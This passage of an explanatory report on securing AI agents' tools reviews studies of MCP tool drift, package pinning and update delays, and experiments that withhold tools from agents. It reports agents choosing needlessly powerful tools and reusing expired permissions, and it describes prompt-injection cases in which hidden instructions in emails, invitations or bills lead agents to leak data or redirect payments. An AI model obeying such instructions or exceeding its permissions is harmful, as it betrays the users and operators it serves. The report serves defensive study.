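All of these checks examine the definition or the call, so none can detect a change in what the server does with a valid call. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often tools' answers change while the recorded version stays the same. The researchers installed exact versions of 18 published MCP servers, choosing reputable ones that needed no access key. Two turned out to need one to start, which left 16 servers with 59 read-only tools. The researchers sent each tool a set of test requests three times to learn how much its answers normally vary, then repeated them eleven times over eleven weeks.

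Seven of the 59 tools changed by more than their normal variation. Three of these report the weather or air quality, and their answers changed because conditions did. Another recommends pages from the documentation of AWS, Amazon's cloud service. On a scale from 0 for identical answers to 1 for completely different ones, its answers had changed by 0.10 after a day, 0.54 after 22 days and 1.00 after 55. The researchers attribute this to the online service behind the tool but did not identify the exact cause.

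The other three changed when the researchers reinstalled some servers at the same version numbers. Those servers rely on a software kit that accepts a wide range of versions of another library, which generates the error messages. Pinning the main package did not pin this library, so the error messages were worded differently after the reinstall.

Chen and colleagues found no evidence of malice in any of the seven cases, so seven in 59, or about 12%, isn't a rate of suspicious changes. Some changes are expected, since a weather tool's answers should vary over eleven weeks. The census covers a small, selected group of tools, but it shows that pinning a tool's version doesn't guarantee that its answers stay the same, and that the cause can be either an online service or a library on the user's own machine.

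### Comparing answers with recorded ones

ProbeID, the system Chen and colleagues propose, identifies a tool by its answers to test requests. At approval, it sends the tool up to 512 requests and stores the answers, leaving out details that always vary, such as the time. Before a later use, it secretly picks some of the requests, sends them again and measures how far the new answers differ from the stored ones. If they differ too much, it refuses the tool.

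The check can find smaller changes when it uses more requests. If an altered tool answers a fraction p of all requests differently, then m randomly chosen requests include at least one of these with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m. For a tool that differs on 15% of requests, eight requests give a 73% chance of including one.

However, a single difference may be ordinary variation, so ProbeID accepts a tool if the average difference is no more than s + √(ln(2/δ) / 2m). Here s is the tool's normal variation, m is the number of requests, and δ is the accepted risk of error, which the researchers set at 5%. The second term is about 0.06 with 512 requests and 0.24 with 32. With one request it is 1.36, so the tool always passes, because a difference can't exceed 1.

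When the researchers applied the rule to their own census, with up to 32 requests for each tool, it refused only three of the seven changed tools. Three of the four that it accepted had just one recorded request, and the fourth had answers that varied too much from the start. Even with the full set of requests, the rule missed small changes. In a separate test with 22 tools that ran locally, it accepted altered versions that changed one answer in twenty in 14 cases, because 0.05 is less than 0.06. A more exact calculation, which the researchers added after seeing these results, could detect such changes, but one version of it also refused every legitimate update that changed a tool's answers.

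They also tested whether the method protects an agent by giving one 16 tasks and secretly replacing the tool servers with copies that returned some wrong values. Without ProbeID, the agent received 93 wrong answers in 1,476 calls that the researchers could check, and these affected 15 of the 16 tasks. With ProbeID and the full set of requests, it received 20 in 1,159 calls, affecting nine tasks, while ProbeID refused another 102 calls. The benchmark scored every task as a success in all conditions, so its scores did not show that the agent had been working with wrong values.

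The remaining 20 errors came from two tools whose test requests never triggered the altered behaviour, and more requests of the same kind would not have helped. One tool calculates with a table of numbers that the user must create beforehand. The test requests named tables that didn't exist, so the genuine tool and the altered one returned the same error message. The other tool accepts complicated lists of conversions, and ProbeID could generate only seven different requests for it, none of which involved an altered conversion.

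ProbeID can't detect a change that doesn't affect a tool's answers. A tool that adds a hidden recipient to an email can return the same confirmation as before, so ProbeID would have accepted the malicious postmark-mcp. It also can't safely test an email tool on a live account, because each test request would send a message. Chen and colleagues recommend using an isolated copy for tools that change data, but a supplier may not offer one. If a tool was already malicious at approval, ProbeID stores that tool's answers as the standard.

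The checks also require many test calls. In a run with genuine tools, ProbeID made about 135,000 test calls for an agent that made 1,417 calls of its own. A simpler comparison, which counts any difference between two answers as a full mismatch, needed about 8,400 test calls in the run with altered tools and left 22 wrong answers. That comparison works well for calculators and unit converters, but less well for tools whose answers vary.

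### Pinning a local package and pinning a remote description

People use "pin" both for fixing a program on their own machine and for fixing the description of someone else's service. The two kinds of pin give very different protection. If a company installs a package locally and records hashes of it and of every library it uses, the supplier can't change that code from outside. The package is then much like a Linux kernel with its modules already in memory. The pin has to include the libraries, as the reworded error messages in the census show.

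A customer of a remote service can lock only the tool's description. Vercel, which makes software for building web and AI applications, offers a program that copies tool definitions from an MCP server into the application's source code. Developers then control which tools exist and how they are described to the model, and any change to the definitions goes through their normal code review. But the tools still call the original server, where the code can still change.

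Some tools combine local code with a remote service. The AWS recommender ran as a package on the researchers' machine but got its answers from Amazon, so even a complete record of the local code wouldn't have kept those answers from changing.

The table shows how three of the controls apply to the changes described above. Except for the census results, the entries are inferred from what changed in each case.

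| Change | Hash of tool definitions | Local package pinned with all its libraries | Comparison of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's replaced start command | Too late | No protection | Too late |
| postmark-mcp's hidden recipient | Not detected | Prevented, if pinned before the update | Not detected |
| Deadbugz's new instructions | Detected in tools if the host checks every list, but not in prompts | Not applicable to the remote server | Not detected |
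| Reworded error messages | Not detected | Prevented | Detectable with enough test requests |
| AWS recommender's new answers | Not detected | No protection | Detectable with enough test requests |

A customer who can't get the supplier's code and run the server in-house can still limit what the server can misuse. If the office gives the calendar supplier an access key that can only read free and busy times, a rewritten "read_calendar" can't return meeting subjects or delete meetings. That kind of limit doesn't work for the email supplier, which needs the full text of every message to send it.

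## How often tools change, and what re-approval and delay cost

Every change to a frozen tool needs a review, but nobody seems to have counted changes in tool definitions across many servers. Two studies from 2026 come close by tracking the official MCP registry, a public catalogue in which anyone can list a server. A registry record gives the server's name, version, a description of up to 100 characters, and the package to install or the web address to connect to. It doesn't contain the tool definitions. A supplier can therefore add a tool without changing the record, or publish a new version with the same tools, and the registry won't show whether the tools changed.

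### Two measurements of the MCP registry

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, reconstructed the registry as it stood at 120 points between 30 April and 28 July 2026. The registry grew from 3,510 servers to 18,966 in those 89 days, and 19,099 different servers appeared in it overall. Bharti hashed every record to see whether anything in it had changed.

On average, 11.9% of the servers listed on a given date had a changed record within 30 days. Changes to the description alone were rarer, at 3.3%, because many of the changes were routine new versions. Of the 18,748 servers that Bharti could follow across at least ten intervals, 75.2% never changed, and the busiest 5% made 61% of all changes.

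The monthly figure is much lower than the daily rate suggests because the same few servers change repeatedly. On a typical day, about 1.47% of records changed. If those changes had been spread randomly across all servers, 36% of servers would have changed after 30 days. The actual share is a third of that.

Bharti runs a commercial service that checks MCP servers, and so has an interest in showing that old checks go out of date. But these results mostly go against that interest, and Bharti has released the data and code behind them.

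*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compares the published versions of each of the 21,643 servers in a single registry snapshot from August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 4,547 (51.1%) had changed their description, packages or web address. Those 4,547 are 21% of the whole registry, which is close to the quarter of servers that changed in Bharti's data. The 51.1% is higher because it leaves out servers with only one version. The two studies also cover different periods, since Kraishan's records go back to September 2025.

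Kraishan counts 40.6% of the multi-version servers as having changed "silently", which means their identifiers stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed. Most of these had a rewritten description, and a supplier may rewrite a description just to make it clearer.

A more worrying kind of silent change affected 370 servers, or 4.2% of those with several versions. They kept their name in the registry but moved to a different host (the machine at the other end of the web address). Kraishan expects that most of these moves were routine. However, neither the registry nor the user's application can distinguish a routine move from a takeover, and people who have already installed the server get no notice. A hash of the tool definitions would stay the same if the new machine returned the same definitions, so a pin should include the address. This would add little work, since Kraishan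 counted 441 such moves, about one for every 49 servers in the registry.

Both studies found that servers change most when they are new. Bharti followed 5,594 servers from their first appearance and counted 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week, but only 6.9 in the tenth. In Kraishan's data, at least half of the servers that ever changed did so within a day of being first published. Many of their suppliers were probably correcting mistakes in the listings. An administrator who waited two months before approving a new server would therefore avoid a good deal of re-approval.

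In 861 registry records, the description states how many tools the server has. Bharti found 248 increases in these numbers, including one from 8 tools to 27 in a single day, and only 17 decreases. Suppliers who advertise a number may be more eager than others to increase it, and nobody checked the numbers against the actual tools. Still, they suggest that tool lists mostly change by growing, and a freeze holds back such additions.

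### From change rates to hours of review

If an office approved 50 average servers, about 6 of them (11.9%) would change in a month. Those 6 would produce about 22 change events (1.47% of 50 per day, over 30 days), and the two or three that change most often would account for 13 of the 22.

The office's workload depends on how often the administrator reviews changes. Reviewing every change as it happens means 22 reviews a month, or five and a half hours at 15 minutes each. If the administrator instead compares each changed server with its approved version at the end of the month, several changes to one server need only one review. That leaves about six reviews and an hour and a half of work, although some reviews will take longer. However, changes then wait two weeks for review on average, and up to a month.

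This calculation rests on three doubtful assumptions: that the office picked its servers at random from the registry, that tool definitions change as often as registry records, and that a person must review each change. If all 50 servers were at least ten weeks old, the rate in Bharti's data would give about 10 events a month instead of 22. A host that hashes only the tool definitions would ignore a new version number. If definitions change as rarely as the registry's short descriptions, only one or two of the 50 servers would need a review in a month. But the registry doesn't show changes that suppliers make on their own servers without publishing a new version. The ProbeID census found that even a tool's answers can change while its version stays the same.

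Nearly all of these reviews will find nothing harmful. Kraishan searched the source code of 14,353 servers for tool descriptions with hidden instructions to the model and found none. The search would have missed disguised instructions, and it checked the code at one point in time, so it didn't cover changes made after approval. But if malicious changes are that rare, an administrator could read harmless edits for years before seeing a malicious one, and may have stopped reading carefully by then. This is a good reason to have six reviews a month rather than 22.

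Watching only the servers that change often would miss most later changes. Bharti ranked servers by their past changes and checked the top 5%. This caught between 26% and 29% of the existing servers whose records changed later, and only about 20% of those with a changed description. Very few servers have any history of changed descriptions, so past changes can't distinguish most of them. It is better for software to compare the hashes of all servers and for a person to review only the mismatches. For the whole registry, this would mean rereading about 39 descriptions a day, compared with 2,700 a day if someone reread all of them every week.

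The reviewer also needs the current text. Bharti's service had issued 747 verdicts (4% of the total) on descriptions that suppliers had since replaced. In about half of these cases, the description was already out of date when the service reviewed it, because it used an old copy of the registry.

Change records may also help reviewers judge a server's supplier before approving the server. In Kraishan's data, servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious weakness in their code, according to an automated scanner. Only 56% of the scanner's findings were real in a hand-checked sample, and the association doesn't show that changes cause weaknesses. A server with many unexplained changes may just have a careless supplier.

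### What pinning costs in ordinary software

Reviewing changes once a month keeps approved versions, and any flaws in them, in use for longer. Programmers have argued about this trade-off for years. Most programs depend on packages that other people wrote, which often depend on further packages. A developer can pin each dependency to an exact version or let it "float", so that the newest compatible version installs automatically. Floating brings in malicious releases as quickly as security fixes.

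In *Pinning Is Futile*, He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) simulated both choices for 20,000 JavaScript projects, using npm, the registry from which postmark-mcp spread. They worked out which packages each project would have installed on five dates over a year, once with the developers' original settings and once with all direct dependencies pinned and never updated.

As expected, pinning left the average project with more outdated direct dependencies (8.8 instead of 6.0) and more packages with known vulnerabilities (2.7 instead of 2.1). The benefit was tiny, because the average number of dependencies that could still update on their own fell only from 432 to 428.

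It fell so little because developers can pin only what they depend on directly. The median project from GitHub had 11 direct dependencies in its finished product but 150 indirect ones, most of which still floated. In projects with more than about 498 dependencies, pinning made things worse. Pinning makes it more common for two parts of a project to require different versions of the same package. npm then installs both versions, and each may bring in further packages.

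The title overstates the results. He and colleagues found it futile to pin only direct packages and leave indirect ones free to change. They recommend that application developers use a lock file, which records the exact version of every package, direct or indirect. The costs are also a worst case, because many developers who pin versions still update them from time to time.

AI agents can have the same gap. A skill may include a script that depends on a package without specifying a version. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes an attack on such a skill, demonstrated by researchers at the security company SafeDep. When the skill is reviewed, the package is harmless or doesn't exist yet. An attacker later publishes a malicious version, and the script installs it on its next run, although no file in the skill has changed. Even a perfect reviewer would have approved the skill. A lock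 file would have prevented the attack with almost no extra work.

### Waiting a few days before installing

A compromise between floating and pinning is to accept new versions automatically, but only after some days. William Woodruff argued for such waiting periods, or "dependency cooldowns", in November 2025. When attackers take over a popular package and publish a malicious version, somebody usually notices it soon afterwards. According to *package managers need to cool down* (2026), eight of the ten attacks that Woodruff examined could reach users for less than a week.

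Later data support a short wait even more strongly. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them and a seven-day wait 40, while the removal time of the remaining release is unknown.

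These are attacks that people discovered and wrote about, often on packages with millions of users. Attacks on obscure packages may last much longer. He and his colleagues cite research from 2020 in which malicious packages stayed available for 209 days on average. Most MCP servers are obscure too, and the median server in Kraishan's census had one GitHub star, the equivalent of a "like". The malicious code in the postmark-mcp update became publicly known about eight days after release, so a seven-day wait would have ended about a day too early.

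Seven days is nevertheless the usual waiting period. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, looked at 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, GitHub's service for proposing updates. By April 2026, 135 of them had set a waiting period, and 64% of the general waiting periods were seven days. Few projects set different waits for different kinds of update. The seven-day figure probably comes from a tool's default rather than a calculation. Warnings from security checkers had prompted 43 of the 75 projects that gave security as their only reason, and zizmor, one such checker, warns by default about waits shorter than seven days. Dependabot itself now waits three days by default, the package manager pnpm one day, and the code editor VS Code two hours for its extensions.

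*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that people who wait rely on others to install the new version, get hacked and raise the alarm, so if everyone waited, nobody would raise it. This is partly true, but security companies also raise alarms. They scan new releases as they appear, as Koi Security did with postmark-mcp, and a wait gives them time to finish even if nobody has installed the release yet.

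Delaying updates also delays security fixes. In *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026) followed 832 flaws in Java packages. In about 82% of cases with complete dates, the corrected version was available before the flaw appeared in the US national vulnerability database, so projects could have installed it before most attackers heard of the flaw. But in 85% of the 1,677 cases in which a project installed the fix, it did so after that disclosure, by a median of 88 days.

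A deliberate one-week wait is short compared with that delay, most of which came from nobody getting round to the update. Projects that had set up Dependabot to propose routine updates installed the fix a median of 10 days after its release, compared with 111 days for projects without Dependabot. Better-run projects may be more likely to use Dependabot, so it may not explain the whole difference. Still, an administrator who freezes a list of tools and gets no reminders, as in ChatGPT's workspaces, is more likely to have the longer delay.

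### A simple model of the wait

A longer wait keeps out malicious releases that someone discovers in the meantime, and it leaves known flaws open for longer. The expected number of break-ins in a year with a wait of w days can be written as

M × u(w) + F × r × w

Here M is the number of break-ins that malicious releases would cause with no wait, and u(w) is the share of those releases still undiscovered after w days. F is the number of security fixes that have to wait, and r is the chance per day of waiting that someone exploits the flaw.

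The table assumes 1,000 similar companies. Without a wait, attackers would use malicious releases to break into 100 of them each year. Each company needs 10 security fixes a year, so F is 10,000. r is one in a thousand, so each day of waiting adds 10 break-ins. These numbers are invented, but for u(w) the table uses Santos-Grueiro's 41 releases and counts the one with no known removal time as never discovered. The last column assumes a fast lane that lets 80% of the security fixes skip the wait.

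| Wait | Break-ins from malicious releases | Break-ins from delayed fixes | Total | Total with a fast lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 day | 12 | 10 | 22 | 14 |
| 3 days | 2 | 30 | 32 | 8 |
| 7 days | 2 | 70 | 72 | 16 |
| 30 days | 2 | 300 | 302 | 62 |

With these numbers and no fast lane, a one-day wait is the best of the five choices, and a 30-day wait is worse than no wait. The first day removes most of the danger from malicious releases, while the danger from delayed fixes grows by the same amount each day.

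The result depends heavily on r, which nobody knows well. If the chance of exploitation is one in ten thousand per day, the best wait becomes three days. If it is one in a hundred, as it might be when criminals are already using a flaw, even a one-day wait does more harm than good. The model also treats every break-in as equally bad and leaves out the harm from updates that break something.

It also assumes that attackers don't adapt. If most companies waited three days, an attacker could write code that does nothing suspicious until the fourth day, as the Deadbugz server behaved normally until the fourth request. Scanners that read the code might still find it, but nobody would notice it from its effects during those three days.

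### A fast lane for security fixes, and how to misuse it

In the table, the fast lane makes a longer wait acceptable. It prevents 24 break-ins with a three-day wait and 56 with a seven-day wait, but only 8 with a one-day wait, because then there is little delay to avoid.

Several tools already let security fixes skip the waiting period. Dependabot's security updates do, according to *package managers need to cool down*. Hex, the package manager for the language Elixir, drops the wait if the installed version has a published security warning. Live kernel patches serve a similar purpose on Linux, but a machine that has disabled module loading can't use them.

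An attacker with a maintainer's stolen password could also try to use the lane by publishing a malicious version and calling it an urgent security fix. If that label is enough to qualify the release, it reaches users within hours, before anyone has examined it. The label may also make a human reviewer hurry.

In the model, with a three-day wait, the fast lane stops being worthwhile if more than about a quarter of malicious releases get through it. The limit is about 9% with a one-day wait and about 57% with a seven-day wait. A company with a short wait therefore has little reason to open a fast lane unless the lane is hard to abuse.

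Hex's rule is harder to abuse than a label because it depends on a warning about the installed version, and the publisher of a new release usually doesn't control that warning. But an attacker could wait for a genuine warning and then publish a version with a higher number than the real fix, and a program that always chooses the newest version would install it. The lane should therefore admit only the exact version listed in the warning as the fix.

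Such a lane would miss some security fixes. In Hasan and colleagues' data, developers had corrected 43% of the flaws without publicly mentioning that the change concerned security. Until the official disclosure, there is no warning to open the lane, so the fix has to wait like any other update. Anyone who studies the change could work out the flaw in the meantime. The 80% in the table may therefore be optimistic.

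Exceptions can also stay open after people have forgotten why they made them. Santos-Grueiro studied an optional pnpm setting that blocks a release if it has weaker evidence of its origin than earlier releases of the same package. Large projects often publish through an automated process that leaves a signed record, while an attacker with a stolen password usually leaves no such record. But maintainers sometimes publish by hand too, especially when they add a security fix to an old version. In a test with the 1,000 most downloaded npm packages, the setting blocked 16 installations, 14 of them because of a single genuine security fix, version 6.3.1 of the semver package. None of the rule variants Santos-Grueiro tried could distinguish a recent fix of this kind from an attack.

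Users get around the problem with exceptions. Among 4,516 public repositories with the setting turned on, 994 exempt exactly version 6.3.1 of semver, which lets in only that known fix. But 290 exempt whole packages, which can let in malicious versions too. For example, the maintainers of axios, a package that many websites use, had published version 0.30.3 by hand, and in March 2026 an attacker published 0.30.4 from the lead maintainer's account. Someone who had exempted the whole package to get 0.30.3 would also have let in 0.30.4.

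### Delay when the tool runs somewhere else

The model applies directly to an MCP server that a company installs on its own machines. The company can wait a day or more before accepting a new version, but accept a named fix sooner.

With a remote server, only changes to the tool definitions have to wait. Few of these are likely to be security fixes, since the supplier can repair the code at any time. F in the model is therefore small, and waiting mostly means that the customer gets new functions later and some calls fail. This seems to favour a long wait.

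But waiting also achieves less with a remote server. npm keeps public copies of its packages, which any security company can examine. A remote server may show its new definition only to its customers, or only to some of their accounts. An office could wait a month without anyone else having examined the new definition. For remote tools, the protection comes mainly from the administrator reading each change, and six comparisons a month leave time to do that properly.

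## Experiments that withhold tools from an agent

The reviewing and waiting are worthwhile only if restricting an agent's tools reduces unauthorised calls. Researchers have tested this by giving agents the same requests with and without certain tools. Their experiments differ in who picks the permitted tools and how long the choice lasts.

### Forbidding tools in words, or withholding them

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compares two ways of keeping an agent from using tools it shouldn't. The first lists the permitted tools in the agent's instructions and forbids the rest. The second removes the rest from the list of tools the model sees.

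Uppala collected definitions of 507 tools for real services, such as the payment company Stripe, and tagged each with a domain such as payments, analytics or identity. Each agent's role permitted tools from only one domain. Uppala wrote 200 requests meant to get agents to use a tool from another domain. A quarter asked for the forbidden action openly, a quarter only implied it, a quarter claimed special authority, and a quarter began with a harmless step. In one request, a user claiming to be the finance chief told an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000.

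Three models received these requests under three conditions. In the first, they saw all the tools from both domains (71 to 182 tools) and got no guidance. In the second, they saw the same tools, but their instructions named every permitted tool and described any other call as a security violation. In the third, a proxy (a program between the agent and the tool servers) removed the forbidden domain's tools before the model saw the list. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

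| Model | No guidance | Permitted tools listed in the instructions | Other tools withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The agents without guidance had no instructions to violate, although Uppala's abstract presents their rates of 48% to 68% as violations of explicit instructions. The useful comparison is between the last two columns. The models chose a forbidden tool in 4% to 37% of the requests when they had written instructions, and never did when those tools were withheld.

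The models also failed on different kinds of request. Even with the list, Qwen chose a forbidden tool in 58% of the requests that only implied the forbidden action. Claude Haiku failed most often, at 22%, on requests that claimed authority, and never failed on those that began with a harmless step. An operator could hardly have predicted these differences. However, Uppala tried only one wording of the instructions, and two of the models are small. Stronger models may obey more reliably.

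Agents also pick needlessly powerful tools when nobody is trying to trick them. According to *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), many models choose tools with more permissions than the task requires, or switch to them after a temporary failure. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tests the mild remedy of showing the model how much each tool is allowed to do. This reduced premature choices of powerful tools by half to two thirds in the larger models, but most models still moved on to the powerful tools after trying the ordinary ones.

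Withholding tools adds almost no delay. Uppala's proxy took a median of 1.5 milliseconds to produce a tool list, and more than 4.4 milliseconds in only 1% of requests. The test ran on a single machine without network delays, but these times are small compared with the half second or more that a model typically needs to respond.

### Why the rate was zero

The experiment counted calls to forbidden tools, and the count had to be zero if the proxy worked, because the proxy had removed those tools from the list. The proxy also checks the agent's role again at every call, so it refuses a forbidden tool even if the model guesses its name or reads it in a hidden instruction. The 200 requests therefore tested only the proxy, not the models' judgement. The method's main advantage is that it doesn't rely on that judgement, so an operator doesn't need to know how obedient a model is.

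Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, got a similarly uniform result with seven models. They compared two filters that reveal tools one step at a time. One shows whatever tool the task needs next. The other also withholds risky tools until a trusted step, such as confirming the recipient of an email, has approved their use. Under attack, every model made the dangerous call in 25% of trials with the simpler filter and in none with the stricter one. The simpler filter exposed the dangerous tool in exactly the same share of trials, 25%. The models had little opportunity to refuse, because that filter usually shows very few tools and the test software, where it could, forced them to pick one.

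Uppala's main experiment also forced the models to call a tool, which probably made written instructions look worse than they are. In a separate test, the models could decline, and each received 100 requests that its permitted tools could not satisfy. With the written list, Claude Haiku called no tool in 99 of them, and Llama called none in 13. With the other tools withheld, Llama called none in 29 and called a permitted tool that couldn't do the job in the other 71. Uppala doesn't report what these calls would have done. Unlike a pointless search, a pointless change to a customer's record may do harm.

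Withholding tools had mixed effects on how well the models handled legitimate requests. Of 140 such requests, Llama succeeded on 78% with the written list and 82% with the other tools withheld. Qwen's success rate fell from 61% to 49%, and Claude Haiku's stayed at about 19%. The proxy didn't refuse any permitted call, so the differences came from how the models chose among the tools they could see.

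A zero rate of forbidden calls also doesn't rule out harm done with permitted tools. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, while a hidden instruction elsewhere gives a different account number. The fraudulent payment uses the same tool and amount as the genuine one, and the agent can't do the user's task without that tool. To stop the fraud, the host has to check where the account number came from. Similarly, in the test with the notes server, the agents deleted the wrong note with a tool they needed to delete the right one. Much more harm is possible if the permitted tools include a shell or a web browser.

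Uppala did not test a freeze either. The proxy allowlists tags, so if someone registers a new tool and tags it "analytics", every analytics agent can use it immediately. The registry did not change during the experiment, and Uppala excludes attacks on it from what the proxy is meant to stop. An operator who wants to prevent additions would also have to freeze the registry.

### The tool filter in AgentDojo

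Uppala's agents keep the same permitted tools for every request, whereas an older defence selects a new set for each task. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark of 97 tasks in a simulated office, chat service, travel agency and bank. It combines these with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases, in which emails, web pages or other data contain the attacker's instructions to the agent.

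The tool filter works before the agent reads any untrusted data. The model receives the user's request and the full list of tools, and selects the ones it needs. The software then removes the others until the task is finished. If the user wants a summary of new emails, the model might keep only the tool that reads them. The agent then can't follow an instruction in an email to forward everything to a stranger, because it has no tool for sending. The filter resembles a Linux machine that disables module loading in the initramfs, since both fix the set of available tools or modules before anything untrustworthy can influence it.

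Without a defence, GPT-4o carried out the attacker's goal in about half the cases (Debenedetti and colleagues give 47.7% in one place and 57.7% in another). The filter reduced this to 7.5%. It also slightly increased how often the agent, when under attack, completed the user's task without harmful side effects, from 50.0% to 56.3% of cases.

The filter did so well partly because, in many of the benchmark's cases, the user only wanted the agent to read something while the attacker wanted it to send or change something. But in 17% of cases, the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attack. If all the attacks that still succeeded were in that group, about 44% of the attacks in it worked, not far below the rate without any defence. The paper doesn't give this breakdown, but the numbers are consistent with a filter that blocks nearly every attack that needs an extra tool and does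 nothing about the rest.

Debenedetti and colleagues point out two more weaknesses. If a user gives the agent several tasks in one conversation, a hidden instruction could make the agent wait until a later task provides the right tool. Clearing the conversation between tasks would prevent this. An attacker may also want only to influence the agent's answer, for example with a hotel listing that tells the agent to recommend that hotel. Restricting tools can't stop this attack because it requires no extra tool.

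### When the plan changes midway

The tool filter relies on the model to predict at the start which tools it will need. Suppose an agent has to buy something from an online shop, and the shop emails it a one-time code at checkout. The agent has to read email to continue, but the user's request didn't mention email, so the filter has probably removed the email tool.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require such a change of plan. All 60 of the tasks they wrote require one. Their tasks are also longer, averaging 7.1 steps compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and each includes at least one genuine instruction from an outside source that the agent has to follow.

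Agents completed very few of these tasks with the filter. Without an attack, GPT-4o completed 32 of the 60 tasks with all its tools and 5 with the filter. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 31 to 1, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 36 to 1. The filter also reduced the attack success rate, from 37.8% to 4.2% with GPT-4o, but an agent that can do so little is also hard to misuse. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends judging such restrictions by wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as by the attacks they prevent. The AgentDyn results support this, because the attack success rate alone would not show how many tasks agents could no longer complete.

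AgentDyn is an extreme test, since every task was designed to disrupt the plan. It also instructed agents never to ask the user for confirmation. In practice, an agent that lacks a tool could stop and ask the user to approve it. This small-scale re-approval might recover many of the lost tasks.

Software can also handle such requests. A defence called DRIFT makes a plan at the start but checks later departures from it instead of refusing them all. With DRIFT, a GPT-4o agent completed 18 tasks on AgentDyn, and attacks succeeded in 0.8% of cases. Both results are much better than the tool filter's, although the agent still failed nearly half of the tasks it could complete without a defence. ToolFence uses a separate model to judge whether a missing tool is necessary for the user's request. With Qwen3-max on AgentDojo, it reduced attack success from 21.2% to zero and lowered task completion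 without attacks by only 2 percentage points. But so few AgentDojo tasks need a change of plan that the benchmark hardly tests this judgement.

### Locking per task and per deployment

A lock for one task solves a different problem from a lock for a whole deployment. If the head of IT freezes the office assistant's tools, the supplier can't add new ones, but the assistant still has the email tool when an employee only asks about Thursday's appointments. Instructions in a malicious invitation can then make it email someone's calendar to a stranger. With a task lock, the assistant would have only the calendar tool for that question, and the attack would fail. The attack could still succeed when the employee asks the assistant to find a free hour and write to a client, because that task needs both tools.

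| Event | Lock for the deployment | Lock for each task |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier adds a tool | Refused until someone approves it | Available to the next task |
| A hidden instruction requires an approved tool that the current task doesn't need | Can succeed | Fails |
| A hidden instruction requires a tool that the task does need | Can succeed | Can succeed |
| The permitted set lacks a necessary tool | Every task that needs it fails until re-approval | That task fails, and the next one gets a new set |

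The table assumes that a task lock can include any tool the servers currently offer. In AgentDojo, the model chooses the tools and nobody reviews its choice. It could therefore select a tool that no administrator has seen, so a task lock alone doesn't prevent unauthorised extension. The two locks work well together if the model can choose only from a set that a person has approved and frozen.

A compromise is to prepare one set of tools for each kind of work. *PRISM* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) finds these sets by experiment. The system runs tasks in a test environment, removes tools, and checks whether the agent can still finish. It then groups similar tasks into roles, about seven on average, and assigns each new task to a role before the agent starts. The roles had 9.9 tools on average, down from 45.7. The agents completed 78.2% of tasks instead of 79.4%, a difference that could easily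 be due to chance. In 486 attack cases from AgentDojo, the share in which the agent took at least one high-risk action fell from 58.2% to 6.1%.

Withholding tools also corrects a weakness of the Linux allowlists, which were mostly based on the assumption that anything used was needed. One agent in the study had to find the cause of a failed software release and report it. With all 47 of its tools available, it used a command terminal to search the logs in 31% of runs, so an administrator who looked at usage would have kept the terminal. But when the researchers removed it, the agent read copies of the logs with another tool and did just as well. Removing that other tool cut its success rate from 93% to 5%.

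The role sets go out of date if the work changes. Luo and colleagues expect agents to fail and to ask users for extra permissions more often when many tasks are of a new kind. The system already asked for them in 6.8% of sessions during the experiments, which used a fixed collection of tasks. A deployment lock has the same problem over a longer period, because the administrator has to foresee months of work.

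### Permissions that outlast their purpose

Adding a missing tool during a task creates another problem, because the agent may still have permission to use it after the step that required it. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) studied this problem in coding agents and built PORTICO, a program that takes such permissions back.

Someone first writes a contract for the task, listing the files and commands the agent may use from the start, others it may request, and the events that end each extra permission. Suppose the agent has to add a time limit to a program's main file and finds that a second file must change too. It requests access, and PORTICO checks the contract and grants temporary access to that file. The agent makes the change and runs the tests. Once the tests pass, PORTICO revokes the access. The agent still has the file's name in its conversation but can no longer open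 or edit the file. The agent cannot end or extend the permission by saying that it has finished or needs more time.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that grants the same permissions at the same moments but never cancels them. In one test, both versions completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent later tried to reuse the expired permission, the version without cancellation allowed it every time and PORTICO never did. In six further cases, a model received a malicious instruction to reuse an old permission to write a file, alter version-control data or contact an outside server. All six attempts succeeded without cancellation, and none did with PORTICO.

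These results follow from the design, as does Uppala's figure of zero, and Santos-Grueiro doesn't present the six cases as an estimate of how often attacks succeed. An unused permission does no harm until something leads the agent to misuse it, and a small check with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 found no violations of the contract even without cancellation.

The experiment also shows how much a strict freeze can reduce an agent's usefulness. On a set of 37 coding tasks, each run five times, agents with a broad fixed allowlist succeeded in 97% of runs. Agents limited to narrow initial permissions succeeded in 21%, and those that could also get temporary permissions succeeded in 87%. On tasks designed to lure agents into forbidden actions, agents with the broad allowlist committed violations in 82% of runs, while agents with narrow initial permissions committed none, whether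 or not they could get temporary ones. The absence of violations was expected because the same contract defined the violations and blocked them.

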